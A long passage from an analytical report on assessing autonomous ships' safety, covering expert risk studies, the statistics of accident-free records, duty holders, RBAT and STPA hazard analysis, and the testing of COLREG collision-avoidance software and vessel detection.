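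The study is a structured set of expert judgments, and its authors rate only about 30% of the results as low in uncertainty. They assumed that the control system would handle most conditions properly and detect unexpected ones in good time, which they call somewhat idealistic. Much of the reduction in collisions comes from this assumption, so the study is not evidence that any real system will achieve it. Their rules for consequences, by contrast, worked against unmanned ships by making "worse" easier to assign than "better". Groundings and collisions also make up only 52% of the sample, compared with 73% of accidents worldwide, so a more typical mix would have favoured unmanned ships.

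A flag state can still use the result, which suggests that the software's benefit does not depend on removing the crew. A ship that lets software keep the lookout could gain much of the reduction in collisions and still have a crew to fight fires. Wróbel, Krata and Montewka argue in *Towards the Development of a Risk Model for Unmanned Vessels Design* that the survival of a ship with nobody on board after an accident will depend on how well its designers anticipated the scenario, and possibly on remotely controlled equipment.

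### What an accident-free record can show

The most convincing evidence would be a long record of safe operation. A short calculation shows how long. Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per ship per year. The probability of getting through n ship-years without one is then e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

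e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n.

After 100 ship-years without an accident, the rate could therefore still be as high as 3% a year. Showing that it is below an illustrative 1% takes 300 accident-free ship-years, or ten ships for thirty years. Showing that it is below the Greek rate of 0.43% takes about 690. If one accident occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the 300 ship-years become roughly 470. For a disaster that happens to a conventional ship once in a thousand years, the record would have to cover 3,000 ship-years without one.

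A regulator who required this test would also reject most ships that deserved approval, after waiting for decades. An autonomous ship as safe as the Greek average has only a 5% chance of completing 690 ship-years without an accident. One that is twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even one that is ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

In practice the record is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. A constant rate requires the ship to stay the same, but its makers will update the software, and after each major update it is unclear how much of the earlier record still applies. Ten ships that run the same software share its defects, so an uneventful decade in the Baltic is little evidence of how all ten would perform in a crowded strait in Asia. And if remote operators stepped in whenever the software hesitated, the record reflects the software and the operators together,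 so it would not justify giving each operator more ships.

Approval therefore has to rest mainly on argument and testing. In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) note that most autonomous vessels so far have relied on case-by-case approaches within limited operational envelopes. They work for a safety engineering firm and want more standardised methods for the software, but they would keep the safety case as the overall argument and widen the limits gradually. A narrow envelope makes the argument manageable, since a ship that sails one route in daylight needs evidence only for those conditions.

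Under the Code, a flag state may issue provisional certificates for a set period and area once the individual systems have passed their tests. The ship may then start work while full-scale testing continues, but it should have extra safeguards during that time, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For example, a ship designed to sail without a crew might carry one for its first year. The record from a few ship-years of such operation can reveal a high accident rate and show whether the assumptions in the risk assessment hold at sea, but it is too short to establish that the rate is low.

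### Who has to accept the risk

The flag state makes the formal decision and may attach operating conditions to it. It mostly sees documents, namely the ConOps, the risk assessment and the test results. The submitter should identify the relevant stakeholders, and discussions should begin as early as possible. The party that wants approval therefore has the first say in who is consulted, and the Code doesn't require any of those stakeholders to agree.

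A coastal state bears risks that it did not approve. If a ship grounds off its coast, oil can reach the state's beaches and its rescue services have to respond. The state will care about traffic density, pollution and whom to call when the ship behaves unexpectedly. It may add its own safety measures, so it can in effect apply a second test of whether the risk is acceptable.

Insurers can refuse too, or charge so much that the ship makes no commercial sense. They normally price a risk from past claims, and autonomous ships have hardly any. Wróbel and colleagues reported in 2017 that insurance companies were rather sceptical of unmanned ships. They also mentioned a compromise for short routes, in which crewed vessels would escort unmanned ones in convoy. A decade of trials may have changed some insurers' minds, but autonomous ships still have too few ship-years of operation to provide reliable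 claims data.

Crews of other ships have no say in how much risk is acceptable, but they meet the autonomous ship at sea and have to trust that it will give way. They may also lose a rescuer. In some of the collisions that Wróbel and colleagues studied, one crew had to abandon ship and another vessel picked up the survivors. An unmanned ship could do this only if its designers had provided for it. The public ashore is further from the danger and knows less about it, and is likely to judge the technology by its first serious accident.

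At a conference on maritime safety, Livia Spera, general secretary of the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF), objected to the phrase "human element" as impersonal and asked people to talk about workers instead, according to ETF's *Protecting Seafarers and Fishers to Strengthen Safety*. Her objection also applies to the benchmark, because an average level of safety can hold steady while a smaller crew works longer hours to maintain it.

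Seafarers are less hostile to AI advice than one might expect. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of students and professionals, conducted through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. They looked at images of two traffic situations, one clear and one crowded, first without and then with advice from a "maritime assistant". After each situation, they rated the assistant on a five-point scale.

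Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive, suspicious or unreliable, with a median score of 2. The median for positive statements about trust was 3, the neutral point. Trust hardly differed between the two situations, and there were no significant differences by age or experience. Most respondents said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. In their written answers, they valued it for aiding awareness and giving young officers confidence. They worried about faulty sensors, interference with satellite positioning, and junior officers who would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves.

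These findings concern software that advises an officer, who still makes the decision. The survey did not cover ships that decide alone, it showed only correct advice, and people who finish a survey about new technology may like it more than their colleagues do. The neutral scores still show that good advice in two static scenes was not enough to win the trust of this group, half of whom had commanded or kept watch on a ship. Passengers might have stricter standards because they can neither check the system nor take over from it, but the Code doesn't cover passenger ships.

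### Duty holders: putting a name to the risk

With so many parties involved, each can easily assume that another has accepted the risk. The UK Ministry of Defence deals with this by naming the person who must accept it, under a duty-holder system created after the 2009 Haddon-Cave report on the loss of a military aircraft. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, explains how the system works in the Royal Navy, where Spayne serves as a weapon engineer.

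Duty holders have to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and their seniority determines how severe a risk to life they may accept. A commanding officer can accept minor risks, but major ones go up the chain to someone senior enough to accept them. An officer who has to breach the rules in an emergency, without time to ask first, remains accountable for the breach, whatever the risk to life.

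The evidence reaches duty holders along two paths. Equipment authorities make the case that a ship or weapon is "safe to operate", and the Naval Authority certifies it. Training authorities and commanding officers make sure people "operate safely". Spayne and colleagues compare this to a car's roadworthiness certificate and the driver's licence. The split works because the machine does not make the operator's decisions.

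Autonomous software makes decisions that neither equipment authorities nor training authorities are well placed to assess. Equipment authorities have methods for predictable machines, while training authorities know how to examine people but are not equipped to check the data from which software has learned. Spayne and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined fire. A ship's software concludes that the engineers in a compartment can neither put the fire out nor escape before it reaches leaking fuel. It seals the compartment and floods it with gas, which saves the ship and kills the engineers. A human chief engineer might have done the same, but would have been a trained officer whom a commander had chosen to trust with that decision.

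They propose a third category of evidence, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely", with specialists assessing the software's training and behaviour. They were still validating the proposal through interviews when they published it, and they expect that some autonomous systems will never qualify. They also suggest asking at the outset whether the job needs autonomy.

Merchant ships do not fight, so civil regulators have less reason than navies to let anyone accept exceptional risks, but the practice of naming the person who accepts a risk is still worth copying. The Code's chapters on approval and risk assessment give the decision to an administration and do not require an individual to sign for the remaining risk. A named official at the flag state, or a named director at the shipping company, would have a personal reason to ask which conventional ship the submitter chose for the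 comparison, and why.

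## Finding the hazards that a division of tasks creates

A named official can accept only the risks that somebody has found. Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by asking how each part of a ship could break and what would happen next. If they know how often a type of cooling pump fails, they can estimate how often the engine will overheat and decide whether to fit a second pump. This method misses many hazards that come from dividing tasks between people and software, because these hazards can cause an accident even when every part is working.

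### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The Code has two terms for failures that do not start with a broken part. IMO defines a systematic failure as the consequence of inadequate work processes at any stage of a system's life. A systemic failure arises from flaws in the system's structure, including unforeseen interactions. If the specification for a detection system lists ships, buoys and motorboats but not rafts, the software will ignore a raft even though it is working as specified.

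Engineers can estimate from experience with thousands of similar parts how quickly pumps and circuit boards wear out, but software fails without wearing out. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) explains that all software failures are systematic or systemic, even when they seem random. The defect is usually there from the first day and stays hidden until particular circumstances expose it. A second computer running the same program offers little protection, because it will react in the same way to an input that the designers did not expect.

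The combination of a person and software can also fail when neither has failed individually. For example, a navigation system might mark a faint radar contact as uncertain and wait for the remote operator to classify it. The operator sees the mark and assumes that the system is tracking the contact and will turn if necessary. Both follow their instructions, and the ship holds its course towards the contact. An analyst who checks the radar, the software and the operator separately will not find this hazard.

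### What a small crew may miss

Before RBAT, EMSA commissioned a study called SAFEMASS, which looked for hazards of this kind on ships with few people on board. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020) covers highly automated ships with qualified operators on board, a bridge that is sometimes empty, and no monitoring or control from shore. The three designs studied were a domestic passenger ferry in Norway, a container ship sailing between Bremerhaven and Kristiansand, and an ocean-going bulk carrier.

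Industry experts identified hazards in a two-day workshop. The team then drew fault trees for a collision and a capsize. A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

In the collision scenario, the operator must receive an alarm, reach the bridge, understand the situation and act. Any of these steps can fail. The alarm may not sound because designers set its limits incorrectly, or because the operator's portable alarm has a flat battery. The operator may be inside a tank, or may stay away because the automation has coped with similar situations before. If the operator on duty misses the alarm, the only other operator may be asleep. An operator who reaches the bridge may be out of practice and trust the software when it is wrong, or distrust it and override a correct manoeuvre.

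The capsize scenario develops more slowly. More sensors can produce more alarms, and a busy operator who wants to leave port on time may acknowledge them without looking for the cause. The ship can then sail with a damaged cargo hatch and a poorly chosen route, neither of which seems critical by itself. If the route leads into a storm, waves on deck can flood the hold through the damaged hatch.

Øie and colleagues recommend, among other things, that operators be able to follow radio traffic and basic navigational information away from the bridge. The findings are expert judgments about ship concepts, so they show what could go wrong but not how often. They also leave out hazards of remote control, such as losing the link to shore.

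### From a map of functions to a worst outcome

DNV developed the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for EMSA between 2020 and 2024, mainly to help national authorities analyse preliminary designs. In 2023 the European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session* proposed RBAT to IMO as a way to assess autonomous ships.

An RBAT assessment has 19 steps. Analysts first break the ship's mission down into phases such as arrival in port, operations such as docking, functions such as manoeuvring, and control actions such as adjusting speed. They continue until each control action has only one agent performing it. They also list the other systems and people that each action depends on.

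For each control action, they then consider eight ways in which it could become unsafe:

- the agent does not perform it;
- the agent performs it when nobody needs it;
- it is unfit for the situation;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it is too strong or too weak;
- it stops too soon;
- it goes on for too long;
- the system that receives the command ignores or rejects it.

Each of these eight ways may have six kinds of cause: random hardware failures, systematic failures, systemic failures, operator failures, environmental conditions and deliberate acts such as hacking. A single function therefore has 48 combinations. Analysts may merge combinations that lead to the same outcome and call for the same safeguards, but they should record that they have considered all eight ways.

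A failure causes harm only in certain circumstances. A ship that loses its steering, for example, can run aground only in shallow water. Kvinnesland and colleagues call such circumstances enabling conditions and rate the ship's exposure to them in each phase of the voyage. Exposure is low if the condition is present for less than 1% of the operating time, medium from 1% to 10%, and high if it is more than 10%.

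Analysts next describe the worst credible outcome if nothing intervenes, taking account of any operating restrictions. For example, a ship that loses control in a harbour with a 5-knot speed limit might only injure people if it hits another ship, but could kill everyone in a rowing boat. The two highest of RBAT's five severity grades are "severe", for a single death, and "catastrophic", for more than one.

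### Counting safeguards instead of failures

Analysts then look for what would prevent that outcome. They first check whether the system can detect, isolate and recover from its own faults, for instance by switching to a spare controller. They then list up to four further safeguards, called mitigation measures in the current version of RBAT and mitigation layers in older ones.

A safeguard counts only if it suits the hazard, is available when needed and still works after the original failure. It should also be independent of that failure and of the other safeguards. If it relies on a person, that person should be able to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out in time. Analysts have to assess the second safeguard as if the first had achieved nothing.

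The number of qualifying safeguards determines how effective the protection is:

| Independent safeguards | With built-in fault handling | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | Low |
| One | Medium | Moderate |
| Two | High | Medium |
| Three | Very high | High |
| Four | Extremely high | Very high |

Analysts combine this grade with exposure and severity to rate the risk as high, medium or low. They do not estimate how likely the software is to fail. According to *RBAT Part 3 Final Report* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024), experts involved in the project judged probabilities unsuitable for systematic failures. In effect, analysts assume that the software will fail at some point and ask what would then prevent an accident.

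This is reasonable for a new system without a record, but it gives developers little credit for good software. Two navigation systems with the same safeguards get the same rating by default, even if one has had years of testing and the other almost none. A developer who wants credit for better software has to argue for it separately, for example in an assurance case (a structured argument backed by evidence). The exposure levels are also coarse. A ship that has small boats nearby 2% of the time is assigned the same exposure level as one that has them nearby 9% of the time.

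Many scenarios have few independent safeguards and are rated medium risk. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend comparing such a scenario with the same unsafe condition on a ship with a normal crew. If the two are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable. This again uses the conventional ship as a benchmark, but only for one hazard, which is easier to judge than a whole ship.

### What the tests changed, and what RBAT leaves out

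DNV tried RBAT on three ship concepts in 2022 and continued testing in 2023. It has also applied the method to all the functions of vessels in commercial projects. *RBAT Part 3 Method development* (Hoem and Kvinnesland, 2025) reports that the analysis of safeguards was the most difficult part, and that DNV added a good deal of guidance on it.

Analysts used to record whether each failure would produce a warning. They now assume that any failure may be silent, a change that matters particularly for software. A safeguard therefore counts only if it can detect the problem without an alarm from the failed system.

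These trials show that people can use the method and where they struggle with it. The trials are weaker evidence that the method finds the hazards that matter, because DNV was testing its own tool. A stronger test would compare the hazards that separate teams identify for the same ship, and later check them against incidents at sea.

RBAT does not directly handle an operations centre that supervises several ships. Analysts have to consider separately what happens to the other ships when one needs an operator's full attention. They also examine one function at a time and assume that related functions work as intended. The damaged hatch and the poor route from SAFEMASS could therefore appear in two separate scenarios, each with adequate safeguards, and analysts might never consider them together.

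### A wooden boat at night

In one example, the invented coastal ship from the earlier sections is in coastal transit at night, at 10 knots. Two people are fishing ahead of it in a small wooden boat without lights. The navigation system, which uses a radar and a camera, doesn't detect the boat.

In RBAT's terms, the control action is acquiring information, and it is unfit for the situation. The likely cause is systematic or systemic. Perhaps the specification did not include unlit wooden boats, or the sensors cannot detect them. Testing has to establish whether a particular system can detect such a boat, but the analysis starts from the assumption that it may not.

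The enabling condition is a small boat near the ship's route. If boats are nearby for 4% of the transit, exposure is medium. In the worst outcome, the ship runs down the boat and kills both people aboard, so the severity is catastrophic.

The navigation system can detect a dead camera or a frozen image, but here both sensors are working, so its fault handling does nothing and the protection starts from "low". The separate monitoring software raises no alarm either, because the sensors are delivering data and the ship is following its course.

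Kvinnesland and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a canoe or kayak may not appear on radar and so would not trigger a collision alarm. They conclude that, because fewer safeguards apply, the remaining risk of colliding with one may be higher than that of colliding with another ship, even though ships are more common and more people could die on one.

### Does the operator count as an independent safeguard?

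The last candidate is the remote operator, whom the submitter would probably list as a safeguard. Whether she is one depends on what her screen shows and why the software failed to detect the boat.

If the boat is visible in the camera image but the software mistook it for a wave, the operator has a real chance of noticing it, because a person looking at the unprocessed picture interprets it differently from the software and may not make the same mistake. The picture she receives has to be good enough, and she has to be watching it. RBAT distinguishes active supervision, in which a person watches continuously, from passive supervision, in which a person waits for an alert. Under passive supervision she would get no alert here, because the software took the boat for a wave.

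If neither the camera nor the radar has picked up the boat, she sees only dark water, however attentive and experienced she is. A second operator at the same screen would see the same. She also misses the boat if the software fails to detect it and her display shows only the objects that the software has detected.

An operator who sees only what the same sensors report is therefore not an independent safeguard against what those sensors miss, though she may be an independent safeguard against the software misinterpreting their data. RBAT leads to the same conclusion because a safeguard should work whatever caused the problem, and a person may count as more than one safeguard only if each has its own means of detection. In one of RBAT's examples, an invalid voyage plan, the analysts leave out a third safeguard because it is independent of the others for only some causes.

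The submitter should therefore split the hazard in two. An attentive operator raises the protection from "low" to "moderate" when the software misreads a good image, but protection stays at "low" when the sensors fail to detect the boat. "Low" is the weakest grade of protection, and the outcome has the worst grade. A single entry such as "remote operator monitors traffic" would hide the second case.

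Under the Code, designers should provide more independent layers of protection where the risk is greater. A submitter who counted the operator as a layer in both cases would be claiming one that doesn't exist in one of them. The unmanned ship also compares unfavourably with a crewed ship, because it lacks a separate way to detect a boat that the radar has missed. On a crewed ship, an officer looking out from the bridge might see the boat, although he could miss it too if it were unlit.

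A thermal camera could restore some of it, because it detects the warmth of the people in the boat instead of light or radar echoes. It should have its own processing and alarm, and the operator should be able to slow the ship without going through the navigation system. Separate hardware isn't enough if both detection systems follow the same incomplete specification, because both may ignore the same boat. The owner could also keep the ship away from fishing grounds at night, which would reduce exposure without new equipment.

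### Two other ways to look at the same boat

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back to the controller. They then look for control actions that would be unsafe if omitted, mistimed, or stopped too soon, and for reasons why that might happen. RBAT's eight categories closely resemble STPA's, and Kvinnesland and colleagues take their definition of a loss from the STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas.

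The diagram can extend beyond the ship and its operators to the company and the flag state. Including them could reveal a problem with the wooden boat that an RBAT analysis of the ship's functions might miss. If the ship passes close to an unlit boat without detecting it, nothing enters the log. The company then sees no near misses on record and may ask the flag state to relax the limits on night sailing. An analyst using STPA would ask how the company or the flag state could learn about boats the ship never detected, and might propose trials with decoy boats or a way for fishermen to report close passes. STPA doesn't grade risks or count safeguards, so a flag state that wants more layers for greater risks still needs another method.

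Ramos, Utne and Mosleh's concurrent task analysis sets out what people and software do in parallel during a particular scenario and where one depends on the other. It is well suited to finding cases where the operator and the navigation system each leave a faint contact to the other, because it shows side by side the periods when each is waiting.

It can also show whether the operator has time to help. At 10 knots, the coastal ship covers half a nautical mile in three minutes. Suppose the boat first appears on the operator's camera at that distance, while she is approving another ship's arrival manoeuvre, which takes her four minutes. RBAT analysts should reject her as a safeguard if she cannot respond in time, but they may not notice the conflict unless they compare both ships minute by minute. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend analysing the operator's actions in more detail when it is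 uncertain whether she can respond in time.

Concurrent task analysis can only examine a scenario that somebody has already chosen. If nobody has thought of an unlit wooden boat, a detailed timeline of an encounter with a well-lit ferry won't reveal it. A submitter could use RBAT or STPA to find the hazard, then use concurrent task analysis to check each safeguard that depends on a person. In this case, the remedy might be to change the schedule so that no operator handles an arrival while supervising another ship at night.

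## Testing software that avoids collisions

A hazard analysis can identify the safeguards that a ship depends on, but only testing can show how well they work. Collision avoidance is probably the hardest to test of the tasks that owners delegate to software. Its rules come from COLREG, whose drafters relied on the judgment of human navigators. Other ships can approach from any direction at any speed, so no test programme covers every encounter. The software also depends on its sensors, since even an excellent algorithm cannot respond to a fishing boat that they miss.

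### A crossing in numbers

Navigators judge the risk of collision by the closest point of approach (CPA), the point at which two ships will be nearest to each other if neither changes course or speed. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own ship, and v its velocity relative to one's own ship. The time to the CPA and the distance at that time are:

t = −(r·v)/|v|²

d = |r + v·t|

The first formula gives the moment when the distance stops shrinking. If t is negative, the ships are already moving apart.

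Suppose own ship heads north at 12 knots. Another ship, 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of it, heads west at 12 knots. With east first and north second, the relative position r is (4, 4) and the relative velocity v is (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12). Then r·v = −96 and |v|² = 288, so t is a third of an hour. By then the relative position is (4, 4) − (4, 4) = (0, 0), so the ships collide in 20 minutes.

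Under COLREG rule 15, own ship must give way because it has the other ship on its starboard (right-hand) side. The other ship must keep its course and speed. The table applies the same formulas to several actions own ship could take, assuming for simplicity that it turns or slows instantly.

| Own ship's action | Distance at CPA (nautical miles) | Passes the other ship |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Collision |
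| Turns 5° to starboard at once | 0.25 | Astern |
| Turns 30° to starboard at once | 1.46 | Astern |
| Turns 30° to starboard after 10 minutes | 0.73 | Astern |
| Turns 30° to port at once | 1.46 | Ahead |
| Slows to 6 knots at once | 1.79 | Astern |

Making the same turn 10 minutes later halves the resulting distance. Turning to port gives exactly the same distance as turning to starboard, but takes own ship across the other ship's bow, which rule 15 requires ships to avoid if circumstances allow. Both turns would therefore get the same mark in a test that measures only distance. To test compliance with COLREG, a program also has to check which way the ship turned, when it turned, and whether the turn was noticeable from the other ship.

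### Turning the rules into formulas

Researchers write such checks in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. Its operators include "always" and "eventually", and each can have a time limit. Krasowski and Althoff wrote parts of COLREG in temporal logic in 2021 and extended their rules in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024).

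Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, adapt those rules for a ship that has to give way. In slightly simplified form, their formula for a crossing is:

always ( crossing lasts for time p ⇒ eventually, within a further time m, a large enough turn to starboard, and eventually, within 2m, no collision course )

The program also needs a definition of a crossing. The other ship must be within a certain sector, have a heading within a certain range, and be on course to enter a protected zone around own ship within a set time. This last condition is essentially the CPA calculation with limits on distance and time.

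If the formula requires a turn of, say, 20°, the prompt 30° turn to starboard passes and the turn to port fails, as it should. Slowing to 6 knots also fails, because the formula checks only for changes of course. But COLREG allows a ship to give way by changing speed, and in this encounter slowing down leaves more room than the starboard turn. A tester who relied on the formula alone would wrongly report a violation.

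In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues at DNV (2025) measure changes in both course and speed. They cover rules 2, 6, 8 and 13 to 17, and focus particularly on rule 17, which governs the ship that must keep its course. That ship may act if the other fails to give way, and must act if a collision becomes imminent.

As an example, they let such a ship manoeuvre from 7 minutes before the CPA, require it to manoeuvre at 5 minutes, and treat anything under 2 minutes as too close. In the crossing above, the ships close at about 17 knots, so the other ship would hold its course until the two were 2.0 nautical miles apart and would have to act by 1.4 miles. It should never let own ship come within 0.6 miles. The formula checks only the first and last of these limits, so a ship that acts after the 5-minute limit can still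 pass the test.

Formulas can also conflict with COLREG when testers rank them. Krasowski and Althoff give the duty to keep course the lowest priority, and apply the give-way rules whenever the other ship's change of course makes own ship the one to give way. Pedersen and colleagues point out that this may breach rule 13(d), under which an overtaking ship must keep clear of the other until it is well past, however the angle between them changes. Without this rule, a faster ship could start to overtake, alter course and leave the slower one to avoid it.

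### What the formulas leave out

COLREG uses terms such as "ample time", "safe speed" and "safe distance" without defining them in numbers. Testers must choose the numbers, which may depend on the ship and the waters. For "ample time", Pedersen and colleagues draw a region around each ship that grows with its speed, and require that the two regions never overlap. For "safe speed", they lower the permitted maximum as visibility falls, traffic increases or the shore gets closer, using weights that the tester chooses. They plan to adjust such values by studying past traffic and accidents and by interviewing navigators.

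The rule that requires action in ample time also requires due regard to good seamanship, but the formula has no separate term for that. An officer might know that the ferry on the starboard bow always turns off at the next buoy, and sensibly hold back from a confusing manoeuvre. A fixed limit would count this as late action. One could add a rule for that ferry, but good seamanship is largely the ability to handle situations that no rule covers.

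When several ships meet, a separate rule applies to each pair, so one ship may have to follow conflicting rules. Pedersen and colleagues simulated a 150-metre ship that met one vessel head-on while another crossed from its port side. The ship had to turn to starboard for the first vessel and keep its course for the second. Neither of the other vessels gave way. They scored the software from −1 to 1 on each rule, with negative scores for violations.

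When own ship only turned to starboard, it passed the oncoming vessel well but came too close to the crossing one. Towards the crossing vessel, it scored −1.00 for rule 17, which requires a ship to keep its course and speed. When it turned a full circle before going to starboard, every score was positive, although two were only 0.01. It scored 1.00 for rule 17 despite the full circle, possibly because the formula allows manoeuvres once the other vessel is close. An officer on that vessel would probably find a full circle hard to interpret.

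Müller and colleagues test only encounters between two vessels, because with more vessels it is easy to construct an encounter in which the ship under test has to break at least one rule. A violation in such an encounter doesn't prove that the software is at fault. The tester has to decide which violation would have been the least bad, and COLREG leaves that decision largely to the navigator.

### How a simulated test works

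In a simulated test, the tester sets the ships' starting positions, courses and speeds. The simulator sends the navigation system the data it would receive at sea, moves the ship according to the system's commands, and repeats this until the encounter is over. Another program then scores the result. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype, developed with Norway's defence research establishment, FFI, that automatically generated encounters and assessed compliance with COLREG.

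*From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) groups existing methods for producing test encounters into three families. Knowledge-driven methods start from the rules and expert judgment, so they can cover each type of encounter systematically, but they miss situations the experts didn't think of. Data-statistical methods use recorded traffic, usually from the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position and course. The resulting encounters are realistic, but dangerous ones are rare in the records, and many small boats don't carry AIS. Generative methods use algorithms to create encounters that aren't in the records. The paper finds that methods for producing many varied, dangerous and realistic encounters remain limited.

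Researchers often demonstrate a new algorithm on very few encounters. For example, *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) reports two, one with a single oncoming vessel and one with several vessels, both near shallow water. The ship using the algorithm travelled at 10 metres per second and stayed at least 552 metres from the other vessel in the first encounter and at least 597 metres from the others in the second. These results show that the algorithm can handle both encounters, but they are almost no evidence of how often it would fail in others.

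Running more random encounters helps only up to a point, because rare failures take so many to find. If the software breaks a rule in one out of 10,000 encounters, a tester needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Trying every combination of conditions is no easier, because ten possible values for each of six quantities, such as the other ship's speed, course and starting position, make a million combinations.

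### Scoring near misses and searching for failures

Testers can search for failures using a score that measures how close a ship came to breaking a rule. In temporal logic, this score is called robustness. If the rule is "always stay at least 1 nautical mile away", the prompt 30° turn in the crossing scores 1.46 − 1 = 0.46, and the delayed one scores 0.73 − 1 = −0.27. The score for an "always" rule is the worst margin over the whole encounter, while the score for an "eventually" rule is the best. If a rule has two parts that must both hold, its score is the lower of the two parts' scores.

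Margins in miles and in degrees can't be compared directly. Müller and colleagues convert them into time, roughly how long the ship would need to break or satisfy the requirement in the worst case. Pedersen and colleagues put all scores on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither method determines what the limits should be, so a score just above zero means only that the ship stayed within the chosen limits.

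In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2023), Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues use these scores to choose the next test. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates the score of an encounter not yet simulated from the scores of similar ones, and gives the uncertainty of its estimate. A tester can simulate a few dozen encounters, fit the model to their scores, and then simulate new encounters whose estimated scores are low or very uncertain. Each result improves the model, and the search moves towards the encounters that the software handles worst.

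In the crossing, for example, the tester might vary the other ship's speed between 5 and 25 knots. If the scores fall as the speed approaches 18 knots, the search will run more tests near 18. It will also run some above 22 knots if that range is untested, because the model's predictions there are uncertain.

The method works best if similar encounters have similar scores, which isn't always true with collision avoidance software. A change of one degree in the other ship's course can make the software treat an overtaking as a crossing and turn the other way. A model that predicts smooth changes in score may miss a narrow band of failures between two good results and assign high confidence to its wrong prediction. Testers can reduce this risk by adding encounters on both sides of every boundary between rules.

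### The same software with three different scores

Müller and colleagues looked for failures to use in training better software. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties, to train a baseline version on random encounters. They then trained three other versions on encounters in which a search had found that the software broke a rule. The other vessel had to obey the rules too, so it couldn't simply cause a collision. They repeated each kind of training with ten random starting points and averaged the results.

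They tested all four versions on 10,000 random encounters and on 10,000 from the searches.

| Result | Baseline | Versions trained on searched encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Random encounters: no violation | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Random encounters: complied when a give-way rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random encounters: reached the destination | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Searched encounters: complied when a give-way rule applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

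One could therefore truthfully report that the baseline complied in 95.7%, 78.3% or 35.9% of cases. The first figure is high because no give-way rule applied in about four fifths of the random encounters, so the ship could not break one. A submitter who reports a compliance rate should say how many encounters tested the rule.

The searches had selected difficult encounters, so the 35.9% does not estimate how the software would do at sea. A flag state needs searches to find where software fails and a sample of realistic traffic to estimate how often it fails. The comparison between versions is also a little unfair to the baseline, because the searched encounters came from the pool on which the other versions had trained. However, those versions also did better than the baseline on random encounters.

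They were also much less likely to reach their destination, which a tester who looked only at compliance would miss. A ship that keeps clear of others but never arrives may also create risks, for example by lingering in a busy channel. These are small research programs that received exact positions for the other vessel, so the percentages can't be applied to commercial systems, but the choice of encounters probably affects test results for those systems too.

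### Testing what the ship can see

A simulator that gives the navigation system the exact position of every vessel tests only the system's decisions. Perception needs separate tests because most modern systems learn to recognise vessels from labelled images, and nobody can tell from the code which vessels they will miss.

*WUTDet* (2026) provides 100,576 camera images for training and testing such systems, with 381,378 labelled ships, many of them small and far away. It reserves about a tenth of the images for the final test. Every vessel is labelled simply "ship", on the grounds that its type is of limited importance for avoiding collisions and hard to recognise at a distance.

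A single category is reasonable for deciding whether something is in the way. But COLREG has different rules for fishing vessels, sailing vessels and ships that cannot manoeuvre freely, so the software also needs to identify the type at some point. A single category also makes it impossible to report error rates by type. A detector could find 99% of all "ships" and still miss half of the rowing boats, if rowing boats make up less than 2% of the test set. The overall rate would be nearly useless for judging whether the software can detect the small boat at night in the previous section.

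A submitter should report misses by type and size of vessel, distance, weather and light, because an overall score depends on the mix of conditions in the test images. Suppose that a detector finds 98% of vessels by day and 60% at night. If 95% of the test images show daylight, its overall score is 96.1%. On a ship that meets half of its traffic at night, the same detector finds only 79%.

The number of separate encounters matters more than the number of images. A tester needs about 300 independent approaches by small boats, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the ship misses fewer than 1% of them. This is the same calculation as for accident-free years. Three hundred images of one boat don't count as 300 independent approaches, because if glare hides the boat in one image, it will probably hide it in the next.

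How early the ship detects a boat also matters. At 12 knots, the ship covers a quarter of a nautical mile in 75 seconds. If it detects every kayak, but only at that distance, it has 75 seconds to decide, turn and get clear. A useful test would record the distance at which the ship first detects each boat and keeps track of it, then use the shortest of those distances in simulations of the ship's manoeuvres.

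### Detecting that the ship has left its design conditions

Test results apply only to conditions like those tested, so paragraph 8.3.2.2 of the Code states that a system should be able to detect whether it is still within its ODD. IMO doesn't prescribe a method, and a designer would probably have to combine several.

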